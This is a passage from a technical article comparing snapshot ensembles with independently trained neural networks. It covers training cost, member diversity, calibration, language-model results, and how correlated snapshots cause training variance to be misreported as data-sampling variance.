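| Six independent networks, 50 epochs each | 300 | 50 | 6 |

Snapshots must be produced in sequence, whereas independent networks can be trained in parallel. With six idle machines, fully training six networks can take no longer than producing six snapshots, so using snapshots saves money but not time.

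Storage can matter for language models, though it rarely does for small image classifiers. At two bytes per weight, the 128 snapshots that Mandal and colleagues collected from a model with 1.8 billion weights take up about 460 gigabytes, while eight independent copies would take up about 29 gigabytes.

Huang, Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of ensemble in 2017, using a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Each independent network trained for 300 epochs. The snapshot ensemble was about as accurate as an ensemble of two of these networks and took as much training as one. When both kinds of ensemble had the same number of networks, the ensemble of independent networks had the lower error.

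Extra computation at prediction time can cancel this saving. If six snapshots match two independent networks, they save one training run, but every prediction takes four more network evaluations. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a prediction on the same image, so training for 300 epochs on 50,000 images takes as much as 45 million evaluations. About 11 million predictions would therefore use up the saving. A research project may never make that many, but a busy online service soon would.

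### Better-trained members or more varied ones?

Snapshots benefit from all the training that came before them. To see how much this matters, Huang, Li and colleagues kept the same cycles and total budget but gave the network new random weights at the start of each cycle. The result is an ensemble of independent networks, each trained for only 40 or 50 epochs. These are the error rates, with a peak learning rate of 0.2 for the snapshots:

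| Network | CIFAR-10: single | CIFAR-10: new weights each cycle | CIFAR-10: snapshots | CIFAR-100: new weights each cycle | CIFAR-100: snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | 5.52% | 6.66% | 5.32% | 24.54% | 24.19% |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 5.43% | 5.95% | 4.73% | 21.38% | 21.56% |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 5.24% | 5.43% | 4.84% | 22.51% | 21.93% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 3.74% | 4.52% | 3.44% | 18.38% | 17.41% |

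On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of briefly trained networks did worse than one network that used the whole training budget. On CIFAR-100 the ensemble beat the single network every time, probably because networks disagree more when there are 100 classes, so averaging helps more. Snapshots beat the briefly trained ensemble in seven of the eight comparisons. Their lead on CIFAR-100 was larger for the 100-layer DenseNet than for the 40-layer one, and Huang, Li and colleagues say this is because a large network is hard to train from scratch in so few epochs.

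For squared error, the ensemble's error exactly equals the average error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose the true value is 10. Two snapshots predict 8 and 9, so their squared errors average 2.5. Because the predictions are close together, averaging them only reduces the error to 2.25. Two independent networks predict 6 and 12. Their squared errors average 10, but their mean prediction is 9, so the ensemble's error is 1. If training is too short and both independent networks predict 2 lower, at 4 and 10, the distance between them is the same, but the ensemble's error rises to 9 because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

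The best choice therefore depends on the total number of training epochs. Huang, Li and colleagues varied this from 60 to 300 for the 40-layer DenseNet, always with six cycles. With fewer epochs, the networks given new weights each cycle quickly got worse, while the snapshots remained competitive. At 300 epochs on CIFAR-100, the networks with new weights had a lower error than snapshots with a peak learning rate of 0.1 (22.51% against 23.34%), but not lower than snapshots with a peak of 0.2. With enough epochs, each cycle is long enough to train a network fully, and independent networks do better than snapshots.

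*Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* (2025) describes a snapshot schedule with four restarts that failed on small training sets because raising the learning rate routinely left the network in the same low-loss region. The researchers switched to replacing the weights at every restart, which was practical because a network trained from scratch converged within 50 epochs.

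A compromise between keeping the weights and replacing them is to add random noise to them at each restart. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) does this to make the members more varied. Mandal and colleagues do it too, with noise that starts at 25% of the weights' standard deviation and falls to 5%. In early experiments with similar language models, however, Baron and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from adding noise.

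### How many independent networks is a snapshot ensemble worth?

An error rate of 17% is hard to interpret without knowing what independent networks would achieve on the same task. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) therefore introduced the *deep ensemble equivalent*, the smallest number of independent networks whose averaged predictions are as good as the ensemble's. They trained over a thousand independent networks for this comparison.

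They measure the quality of the predictions by the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, after a correction called temperature scaling. A classifier turns its final scores z into probabilities, and the correction divides every score by one number, T:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88 when the temperature T is 1 and 0.73 when T is 2. Choosing T on held-out examples removes general overconfidence or underconfidence. Without this step, one method can beat another only because its default temperature suits the test.

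On ImageNet, for example, the average negative log-probability was 0.843 for ten snapshots, 0.823 for five independent networks and 0.935 for one (lower is better). Interpolating between the ensemble sizes gives ten snapshots an equivalent of 3.2 networks. The table also includes fast geometric ensembling, which collects networks over much shorter cycles:

| Task and network | 10 snapshots | 50 snapshots | 10 fast geometric | 50 fast geometric |
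|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 4.7 | 21.9 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 110 layers | 2.0 | 14.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 164 layers | 2.3 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 2.5 | 30.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 5.4 | 18.8 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, 110 layers | 1.9 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, 164 layers | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 4.2 | 16.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
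| ImageNet, ResNet, 50 layers | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Other methods that build an ensemble from a single training run did worse than snapshots in most cases. One fits a normal distribution to the weights late in training and draws networks from it. A hundred of these networks performed as well as 2.0 to 6.0 independent ones on the CIFAR tasks. Leaving dropout on during prediction never performed better than the equivalent of 1.5 independent networks.

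Ashukha and colleagues trained for another 40 epochs to get each snapshot on CIFAR, so 50 snapshots took 2,000 epochs, while one independent Wide ResNet took 300. On CIFAR-100, 50 Wide ResNet snapshots matched 16.2 independent networks, which would have taken 4,860 epochs, so snapshots cut the training by more than half. For the 110-layer ResNet, 50 snapshots matched only 4.7 independent networks, which would have taken 1,410 epochs. The snapshots therefore needed more training as well as about ten times as much computation per prediction. Averaged over the CIFAR experiments, snapshots and similar methods needed two to five times fewer epochs than independent networks for the same quality, but up to 25 times as much computation per prediction. Ashukha and colleagues warn that a poor choice of learning rate or cycle length can eliminate the reduction in training.

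On ImageNet the snapshots almost stopped helping after the first 25. This is what one would expect if they had part of their error in common. Suppose that the predictions of any two snapshots have correlation c across training runs, while those of independent networks have none. If single networks of both kinds are equally variable, the average of m snapshots is as steady as the average of

m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

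independent networks. With c = 0.22, this gives 3.4, 4.0 and 4.2 for 10, 25 and 50 snapshots. The measured values were 3.2, 4.0 and 4.2. On this account, no number of snapshots from that run could replace more than 1/0.22, or about 4.5, independent networks. The match is only suggestive, because the score measures log-probability and not variance. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate schedule was poorly suited to ImageNet, in which case the limit could be raised.

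The score also depends on how well the independent networks were trained. On CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots of the Wide ResNet matched 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues take this as a sign that the independent networks needed longer training or a better schedule.

For images, an alternative to both kinds of ensemble is to average one network's predictions over random crops and flips of each photograph, which requires only one training run and one stored network. On ImageNet, averaging over 50 crops and flips reduced a single network's error from 23.86% to 21.06%, slightly better than the 21.48% from 50 snapshots evaluated on only the central crop. Both methods require 50 evaluations per photograph.

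### Measuring how much the members differ

The simplest measure of diversity is the share of test inputs to which two networks give different labels. It has to allow for accuracy, since weaker networks have more room to disagree. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan calculate how often two networks with accuracies a and b would disagree if their mistakes were unrelated. With C classes, the share is

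a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

Two CIFAR-10 networks that are each 90% accurate would disagree on 18.9% of the images if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. The 90% accurate networks that Summers and Dinneen trained from different initial weights disagreed on only 10.7%, so even independently trained networks make many of the same mistakes.

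Overlapping mistakes limit an ensemble. If two networks are each wrong on 10% of inputs, they could both be wrong on the same 10%, or on only 1% if their mistakes were independent. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, call the share of inputs that both get wrong the *tandem loss*. They use it to decide how much weight each network gets in the ensemble's vote. This makes it safer to include several checkpoints from one run, because a weak or redundant one gets little weight. However, some labelled examples have to be kept out of training to estimate the overlap.

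Huang, Li and colleagues measured how strongly the class probabilities from different snapshots of a 100-layer DenseNet were correlated. Without restarts, the last three snapshots were highly correlated. With restarts, every pair was less correlated, and all the snapshots were about equally accurate. In their other test, described earlier, the error usually rose when they mixed the weights of two snapshots.

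A rise in loss along the straight line between two networks is limited evidence that their predictions differ. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights but none of its predictions, yet a mixture of the original and reordered weights can perform badly. Predictions can also change without a rise in loss. Fort and colleagues followed a curved path of low loss between two independently trained networks and found that the predictions changed considerably along it. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes methods that train members in sequence as crossing regions of high loss to break the straight-line connection. Breaking this connection shows that the weights have moved to a different region, but the predictions still need to be compared separately.

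Fort and colleagues compared snapshots from a single training run with independently trained networks, using small image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Snapshots from the same run made similar predictions, even when their weights had moved a long way. Networks trained from different random starts ended with almost perpendicular weights and disagreed much more in their predictions. They also generated networks near a trained one in four ways, including dropout and steps in random directions. None of these methods combined accuracy and disagreement as well as a new random start did, and the gap widened for harder tasks and stronger networks.

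The two papers use different comparisons, which is why this seems to contradict the finding that snapshots are diverse. Huang, Li and colleagues compared snapshots taken with restarts to snapshots taken without them. Fort and colleagues compared networks from the same ordinary run, in which the learning rate only falls, to networks from independent runs. Both found that networks from an ordinary run are too similar.

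In a smaller experiment, Fort and colleagues trained 18-layer networks with a method that combines restarts with random noise in the gradients, for three cycles of 50 epochs. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks from different cycles of one run differed substantially, but clearly less than networks from different random starts. Restarts therefore appear to recover some, but not all, of the diversity of independent runs. Fort and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the shared starting point.

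### Calibration and unfamiliar data

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right: of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure sorts predictions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, report it for 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on ordinary and heavily corrupted images:

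| Test images | Single network: accuracy | Single network: calibration error | Deep ensemble: accuracy | Deep ensemble: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.4 points | 95.2% | 0.7 points |
| Heavily corrupted | 55.8% | 32.3 points | 57.5% | 20.6 points |

Averaging independent networks nearly eliminated the calibration error on ordinary images. On corrupted images, it removed about a third of the error, and the ensemble was still badly overconfident. Zamyatin and colleagues did not test snapshots, but they tested another shortcut, BatchEnsemble, whose members share one large set of weights and differ only in small scaling factors. Their predictions hardly differed, and the ensemble's calibration error on corrupted images was 30.8 points, close to the single network's.

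Ashukha and colleagues advise against ranking methods by calibration error. A classifier that always gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% has no calibration error, but it is useless. Estimates of calibration error also have a bias that varies between models. Their comparison applies temperature scaling first, so it measures how good the probabilities can be after that correction. On ImageNet, with ten networks in each ensemble, snapshots achieved about 71% of the improvement that independent networks made over a single network, in both error rate and log-probability. The snapshots' probabilities are therefore useful, but they may not be well calibrated without temperature scaling.

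Similar members are a particular problem on data unlike the training set, because networks that make the same mistake can all be confident in it. Fort and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like the entropy gap, compares individual predictions with their average. The divergence was 0.384 for networks from independent runs and 0.153 for networks from a single run. That run had no restarts, so snapshots would probably fall between the two figures.

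### Language models in 2026

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that gives plain snapshots and independent runs of a modern network the same training compute. The closest is by Mandal and colleagues, who gave both approaches 256 epochs on 100 million tokens:

| Use of the 256 epochs | Networks averaged | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs of 32 epochs | 8 | 3.048 |
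| Two runs with 64 cycles each | Up to 128 | 3.028 |
| The same, with each snapshot also learning from the previous one | 128 | 3.003 |

The snapshots did better, but they had several advantages. Mandal and colleagues fitted their weights in the average on held-out text, while the independent networks all counted equally. An epoch also cost more. The model passes through ten of its 30 layers five times, which makes 70 layer passes in all. The snapshot runs did this throughout, and the independent runs only in their second half, for an average of 50. By this count, the snapshot runs used about 40% more computation per epoch. Running the previous snapshot to learn from it brings the difference to roughly 80%. (Mandal and colleagues report that using the extra passes throughout did not improve the independent runs.)

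A comparison with eight networks on each side is fairer. In that comparison, the full snapshot method matched the independent networks after about 67 epochs instead of 256. Each snapshot epoch takes more computation, so the total was about half that of the independent networks. The independent networks would finish sooner if there were enough machines to train them in parallel, since each trains for only 32 epochs.

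Learning from the previous snapshot made successive snapshots more alike, but it improved the ensemble because the members gained more in quality than they lost in diversity. The same tradeoff explains the results when training is very short. With four epochs in total, four independent models trained for one epoch each had a loss of 3.687, and two trained for two epochs each had a loss of 3.501. One ordinary run had a loss of 3.365, well below both, and using snapshots from its last epoch reduced the loss further.

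With a larger training budget, it is better to combine the two methods by taking snapshots from several independent runs. Mandal and colleagues found that a single run with many snapshots was best for budgets up to about 128 epochs, two runs up to about 256 and three up to about 512. Beyond three runs, the differences were around 0.001, no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Each new run takes some epochs to become good enough to contribute, but a run that goes on too long produces worse and less varied snapshots.

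Baron and colleagues, who pool the snapshots from every run, give a rule for when a second run is worth the extra compute. In one of their tests, adding a second run lowered the loss by 0.040, ten times the standard deviation between seeds. They estimate that a second run becomes the best use of compute above about 14,000 × U^1.9 arithmetic operations, where U is the number of distinct training tokens. For 100 million tokens, that is enough to train a model with 400 million weights for about 90 passes through the text. The threshold for a third run is about 3.4 times as high, and doubling the amount of text raises both thresholds by a factor of about 3.7.

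## Can snapshots replace independent runs when separating the two sources?

A grid of 20 training sets with five seeds each takes 100 training runs. If five snapshots from one run could replace the five seeds, the grid would take only 20 runs. But snapshots from one run share part of their training randomness, so the usual formulas include the shared part in the estimated effect of the data. Snapshots can still help if at least some of the training sets have two or more independent runs.

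### Why good predictions are not enough

An ensemble predicts well if the average of its members' predictions is close to the truth. It measures variance correctly only if those predictions also differ by the right amount. Five identical copies of an excellent network would predict well, but their spread would be zero.

For a given training set, the members of a deep ensemble are independent and identically distributed. Snapshots are not independent, because they come from the same initial weights and each cycle continues from the weights the last one reached. Randomness early in the run can therefore affect every snapshot. Snapshots are also not identically distributed, because they have trained for different lengths of time, from 50 to 300 epochs in Huang, Li and colleagues' six-cycle schedule.

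### How training variance gets counted as data variance

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Take one test input, and suppose that on any given training set every snapshot's prediction has the same average over seeds, m(S), and the same variance, P. Let r be the correlation between two snapshots of the same run. If r is not negative, we can write the prediction of snapshot j as

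h_j = m(S) + u + e_j

where u is a deviation that all the snapshots in a run share, with variance rP, and e_j is the snapshot's own deviation, with variance (1 − r)P.

Now train one network on each of several training sets, with a fresh seed each time, and save M snapshots per run. Then apply the nested formulas as if the snapshots were separate seeds. The shared deviation u cancels when we compare snapshots within a run, so the average variance within runs is W = (1 − r)P. It does not cancel when we compare runs, so the variance of the run averages is B = D + rP + (1 − r)P/M. The formulas therefore give

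training variance = W = (1 − r)P

data-sampling variance = B − W/M = D + rP

An amount rP of the training uncertainty is counted as data uncertainty. The two estimates still sum to D + P, so the error can't be seen from the total. Adding snapshots or training sets makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove the error.

With D = 1, P = 4 and r = 0.6, the method reports 3.4 for the data and 1.6 for training. The data share appears to be 68%, but the true share is 20%. Averaging six of these snapshots would still reduce the variance of the prediction from 5 to 3.7, so the same ensemble could do well in a test of accuracy. The table shows how the error depends on r:

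| Correlation between snapshots (r) | Reported data part | Reported training part | Reported data share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 84% |

If the data had no effect at all, the method would report a data share equal to r.

Assuming equal variances and correlations simplifies the algebra but is not essential. If they differ between snapshots, the average variance replaces P and the average covariance between pairs replaces rP. Using a fresh seed for each training set matters more, because if every training set used the same seed, the seed's own effect would drop out, as explained earlier. The data part would then include only the shared part of the interaction, but the total would be too small.

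### What a trend across cycles adds

The calculation assumes that snapshots from different cycles give the same prediction on average, but predictions may drift as training continues. Suppose the five snapshots in a run average 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, respectively, over many seeds. This drift has a variance of 2.5, which adds to the spread within each run. The reported training part rises from 1.6 to 4.1, and the reported data part falls from 3.4 to 2.9 because the formula now subtracts too much. The training figure is close to the true value of 4 only because the drift happens to offset the earlier underestimate. The data figure is still almost three times the true value.

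An average drift is easy to remove if every run saves its snapshots at the same epochs. The snapshots then form the columns of a crossed grid, and the interaction mean square from the crossed formulas replaces W. This removes the drift but not the correlation, so the data part becomes D + rP again.

Huang and colleagues count training time as a possible source of procedural variability, which makes sense if researchers stop training at arbitrary points. If training always ends at the same epoch, drift during training does not make one finished network differ from another, so it should not count as training variance.

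### How correlated are snapshots in practice?

No published study seems to have tested this calculation directly, by saving cosine-restart snapshots across a grid of training sets and seeds and comparing the two ways of splitting the variance. Related experiments suggest r can be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

Huang, Li and colleagues measured a different quantity from r. They correlated the class probabilities of snapshots from one run across many test images, and two accurate networks will agree on most images whatever their seeds. The quantity r concerns a single image across many runs, and it is high if a seed that raises one snapshot's prediction for that image also tends to raise the others'.

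The last section's figures give two rough estimates of r, the correlation between snapshots. If divergence behaves like variance, the ratio of Fort and colleagues' two divergences for photographs of house numbers equals 1 − r, so r is about 0.6 without restarts. For the ImageNet snapshots, which did use restarts, the fitted correlation was 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.22 would make a true data share of 20% appear to be 38%.

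Two scientific applications suggest lower correlations. In *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models*, Weyn, Durran and colleagues (2021) built an ensemble of 32 weather models by taking four checkpoints from each of eight training runs. They found nearly as much spread between the checkpoints of one run as between separate runs. If "nearly as much" means 90% of the standard deviation, r is about 0.2. Their models make long forecasts by repeatedly feeding predictions back in, which may amplify the effects of small differences in the weights.

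*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 snapshots of one run with 100 networks trained from different initial weights. The networks predict the energies of carbon structures and the forces on their atoms. On structures like those in the training data, the two ensembles had similar average uncertainty, which implies a low r. The snapshots were 100 epochs apart, and training used dropout, which may have helped them to differ. But both ensembles were overconfident about stretched or compressed diamond, where most of the reference energies fell outside the predicted range.

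Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 language models with a billion weights each, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across a run's final checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoints can therefore help find noisy benchmarks with little compute, but the correlation does not show that the two kinds of noise are the same size. If r were 0.6 for every benchmark, the variance between checkpoints would always be 40% of the variance between runs, and the two would still be perfectly correlated.

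The closest published analysis is by Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features. Chanin trained four variants with three seeds each, took nine snapshots from each run, and divided the variance of 34 scores between variants, seeds and snapshots. The snapshots did not come from restarts, and the design varied the autoencoder's settings instead of its training data. The last column below is a rough estimate of r from the published shares:

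| Score | Variants | Seeds | Snapshots | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an attribute from one feature | 5% | 71% | 24% | 0.74 |
| Changing one attribute without affecting others (RAVEL) | 25% | 26% | 49% | 0.30 |
| Disabling one classifier by removing 100 features (TPP) | 3% | 8% | 89% | About 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% | About 0 |

All these scores come from the same 12 runs, so a value of r measured for one quantity may be badly wrong for another. The low values also call for caution, because reconstruction error improves steadily during training, and Chanin warns that this trend accounts for some of its variance across snapshots. Some TPP scores vary considerably when the test is repeated on the same autoencoder, which also lowers the apparent correlation.

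*A Deep Learning Framework for Disentangling Triangle Singularity and Pole-Based Enhancements* (2024), a particle physics study, combines snapshots with resampling. It uses 100 snapshots of a classifier, saved between epochs 950 and 1,050, and runs each on 3,000 randomly perturbed versions of an experimental measurement. Because the perturbations change the trained networks' inputs and leave the training set unchanged, the resulting spread reflects measurement error and differences between snapshots, but not data-sampling variance.

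### Placing snapshots inside independent runs

The remedy is to train at least two runs on each training set, with fresh seeds, and save snapshots within each run. With K training sets, J runs per set and M snapshots per run, the analysis has three levels. The example uses D = 1, P = 4 and r = 0.6 again, with two runs per set and four snapshots per run:

| Variance | Expected value | Example |
|---|---|---|
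| V₁: snapshots within a run | (1 − r)P | 1.6 |
| V₂: run averages within a training set | rP + (1 − r)P/M | 2.8 |
| V₃: averages of training sets | D + V₂/J | 2.4 |

Each variance divides by the number of items minus one, and V₁ and V₂ are averages over all runs and all training sets. The two parts are then

data-sampling variance = V₃ − V₂/J

training variance = V₂ + (1 − 1/M)V₁

In the example, these give the correct values, 2.4 − 1.4 = 1 and 2.8 + 1.2 = 4. The formula for the data part is the ordinary nested formula, with the average of each run's snapshots as that run's prediction. It does not require r or equal variances. If the predictions drift, V₁ should exclude the average drift, as before. The results apply to networks trained on the cyclic schedule, and D and P could differ under a standard schedule.

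Chanin's analysis has the same three levels but does not subtract the leftover variance from the level below. To see what chance alone would produce, he simulated experiments with pure noise. The variants' share exceeded 5% in about a fifth of them.

### Estimating the correlation in a pilot

Someone who can afford only one run per training set can estimate r separately. This takes several runs with different seeds on one dataset, with snapshots saved in each. V₁ and V₂ then give

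r = (V₂ − V₁/M) / (V₂ + (1 − 1/M)V₁)

which is 2.4/4 = 0.6 in the example. Dividing the main experiment's reported training part by 1 − r gives P = 1.6/0.4 = 4. Subtracting this from the total of 5 leaves D = 1.

This correction is sensitive to errors in r when r is large. A pilot estimate of r = 0.5 would give an estimate of 1.8 for D, and r = 0.7 would give −0.3. For a single test input, a pilot of ten runs with four snapshots each has a standard error of about 0.15 in r if the predictions follow a normal distribution. Averaging the variances over many inputs reduces this error, but the correction should use the same quantity and the same kind of training set as the main experiment.

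The pilot also estimates P directly, as V₂ + (1 − 1/M)V₁. If P is the same in the pilot and the main experiment, subtracting this estimate from the total is simpler than using the correlation r. Using r is better only if resampling the data changes P but leaves r about the same.

### Discarding early cycles

Dropping the first few snapshots reduces the drift and makes the remaining ones more similar in quality. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) delays the cycles for this reason. On skin-lesion images, the first 20 of 65 epochs had no cycling, and the first snapshot came at the end of that period. The ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than a single network but did worse than independent networks.

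Discarding early snapshots can increase the correlation among those that remain. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes early snapshots as diverse but inaccurate, and later ones as more accurate but more correlated. With a higher correlation r, more of the training variance is counted as data uncertainty.

Selecting snapshots by their accuracy introduces another bias. *Deep Confidence* (2018) predicts how strongly molecules act on a biological target. Some of its cyclic runs did not converge, and it keeps only snapshots whose validation error is below a threshold. This is sensible for prediction, but it removes the seeds that turned out badly, so the remaining spread understates the variance of the full training procedure. When separating the two sources of variance, it is better to decide before training which cycles to discard and apply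 the same rule to every run.

### Is another snapshot or another run worth more?

As explained earlier, the snapshots from one run can replace at most 1/r independent networks. With r = 0.6, that limit is about 1.7, so two independent networks are better than any number of snapshots from a single run.

Saving snapshots requires no extra training if the run is needed anyway and its snapshots are good enough. In a grid of 20 training sets and five seeds, with D = 1, P = 4 and r = 0.6, averaging four snapshots per run reduces the standard error of D from about 60% of its true value to 51%. Adding seven training sets, with five runs each, would have about the same effect. More snapshots per run could reduce the standard error to 49% at best.

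If each extra snapshot requires another cycle of training, the best number depends on its cost. Let c be the cost of another cycle as a fraction of the cost of a full run. For a fixed amount of training, the training randomness left in the average is smallest when

M = √[(1 − r)(1 − c)/(rc)]

In Ashukha and colleagues' CIFAR experiments with a Wide ResNet, c, the training time for an extra snapshot as a fraction of that for a new run, was 40/300, or about 0.13. The best number of snapshots per run then depends on r, the share of training variance that snapshots from the same run have in common. It is about two if r is 0.6 and five if r is 0.2. After that, it is better to start a new run. At least some of the training sets still need two runs, because r cannot be estimated from one run alone.

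### Treating the cycles as posterior samples

Bayesian statistics provides a different argument for using one run. *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) changes the training so that the saved networks approximate draws from the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces such draws with a random walk that visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability.

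Their method keeps the cosine schedule of snapshot ensembles, but late in each cycle every step also adds random noise:

θ ← θ − α∇U(θ) + √(2α) · ε

Here θ is the weights, α is the learning rate, ε is standard normal noise, and U is the negative log posterior (up to a constant), estimated from a mini-batch. The method saves several networks during this stage.

In the earlier example with a single weight, ordinary training gave the weight a variance of η/(2 − η) around the minimum, which shrinks to zero with the learning rate η. With the added noise, the variance becomes (2 + η)/(2 − η), which approaches 1 as η shrinks. If the loss ½w² is the negative log posterior, the posterior variance is exactly 1, so at small learning rates the weight's spread reflects the posterior instead of the learning rate.

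On CIFAR-100, with four cycles over 200 epochs, the best version of the cyclical method had an error of 20.50%, compared with 20.81% for snapshots. Four independent runs of the cyclical method, with 800 epochs in total, lowered the error to 19.19%. On an artificial distribution with 25 peaks, one run found 6.7 peaks on average, while four runs together found 24.4.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the samples approach the posterior under certain conditions. The slope of U must not change too abruptly, U must pull the weights back when they wander far away, and the noise from mini-batches must stay within bounds. The proof leaves out the high-learning-rate stage of each cycle. For averages over the samples, the bound on the bias after K steps is of order

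1/(α₀K) + α₀

where α₀ is the peak learning rate. Training for longer shrinks the first term but not the second, so with a fixed peak rate the method may remain biased. The neural-network experiments also used tempering, which divides U by a chosen temperature T. In the one-weight example, this would make the variance about T instead of 1, so the size of the spread would depend on a setting. More generally, Huang and colleagues note that the errors of approximate posteriors can be hard to quantify.

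Even a perfect posterior sample would not measure D or the P of ordinary training. Suppose we estimate an average, and the mean of our measurements has a variance of 1 across datasets. If the prior also has a variance of 1, the posterior variance is 0.5. The Bayesian estimate lies halfway between the measured mean and the centre of the prior, so its variance across datasets is D = 0.25. We can calculate the estimate exactly without a random seed, so P = 0. The posterior variance of 0.5 therefore differs from D, from P, and from their sum of 0.25.

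To find D for the Bayesian estimate, we would have to repeat the sampling on several training sets and compare the averages. If each run visited only some of the posterior's peaks, the averages would also depend on the seed. We would then need at least two independent runs of the sampler on some of the training sets, as we do with ordinary snapshots.
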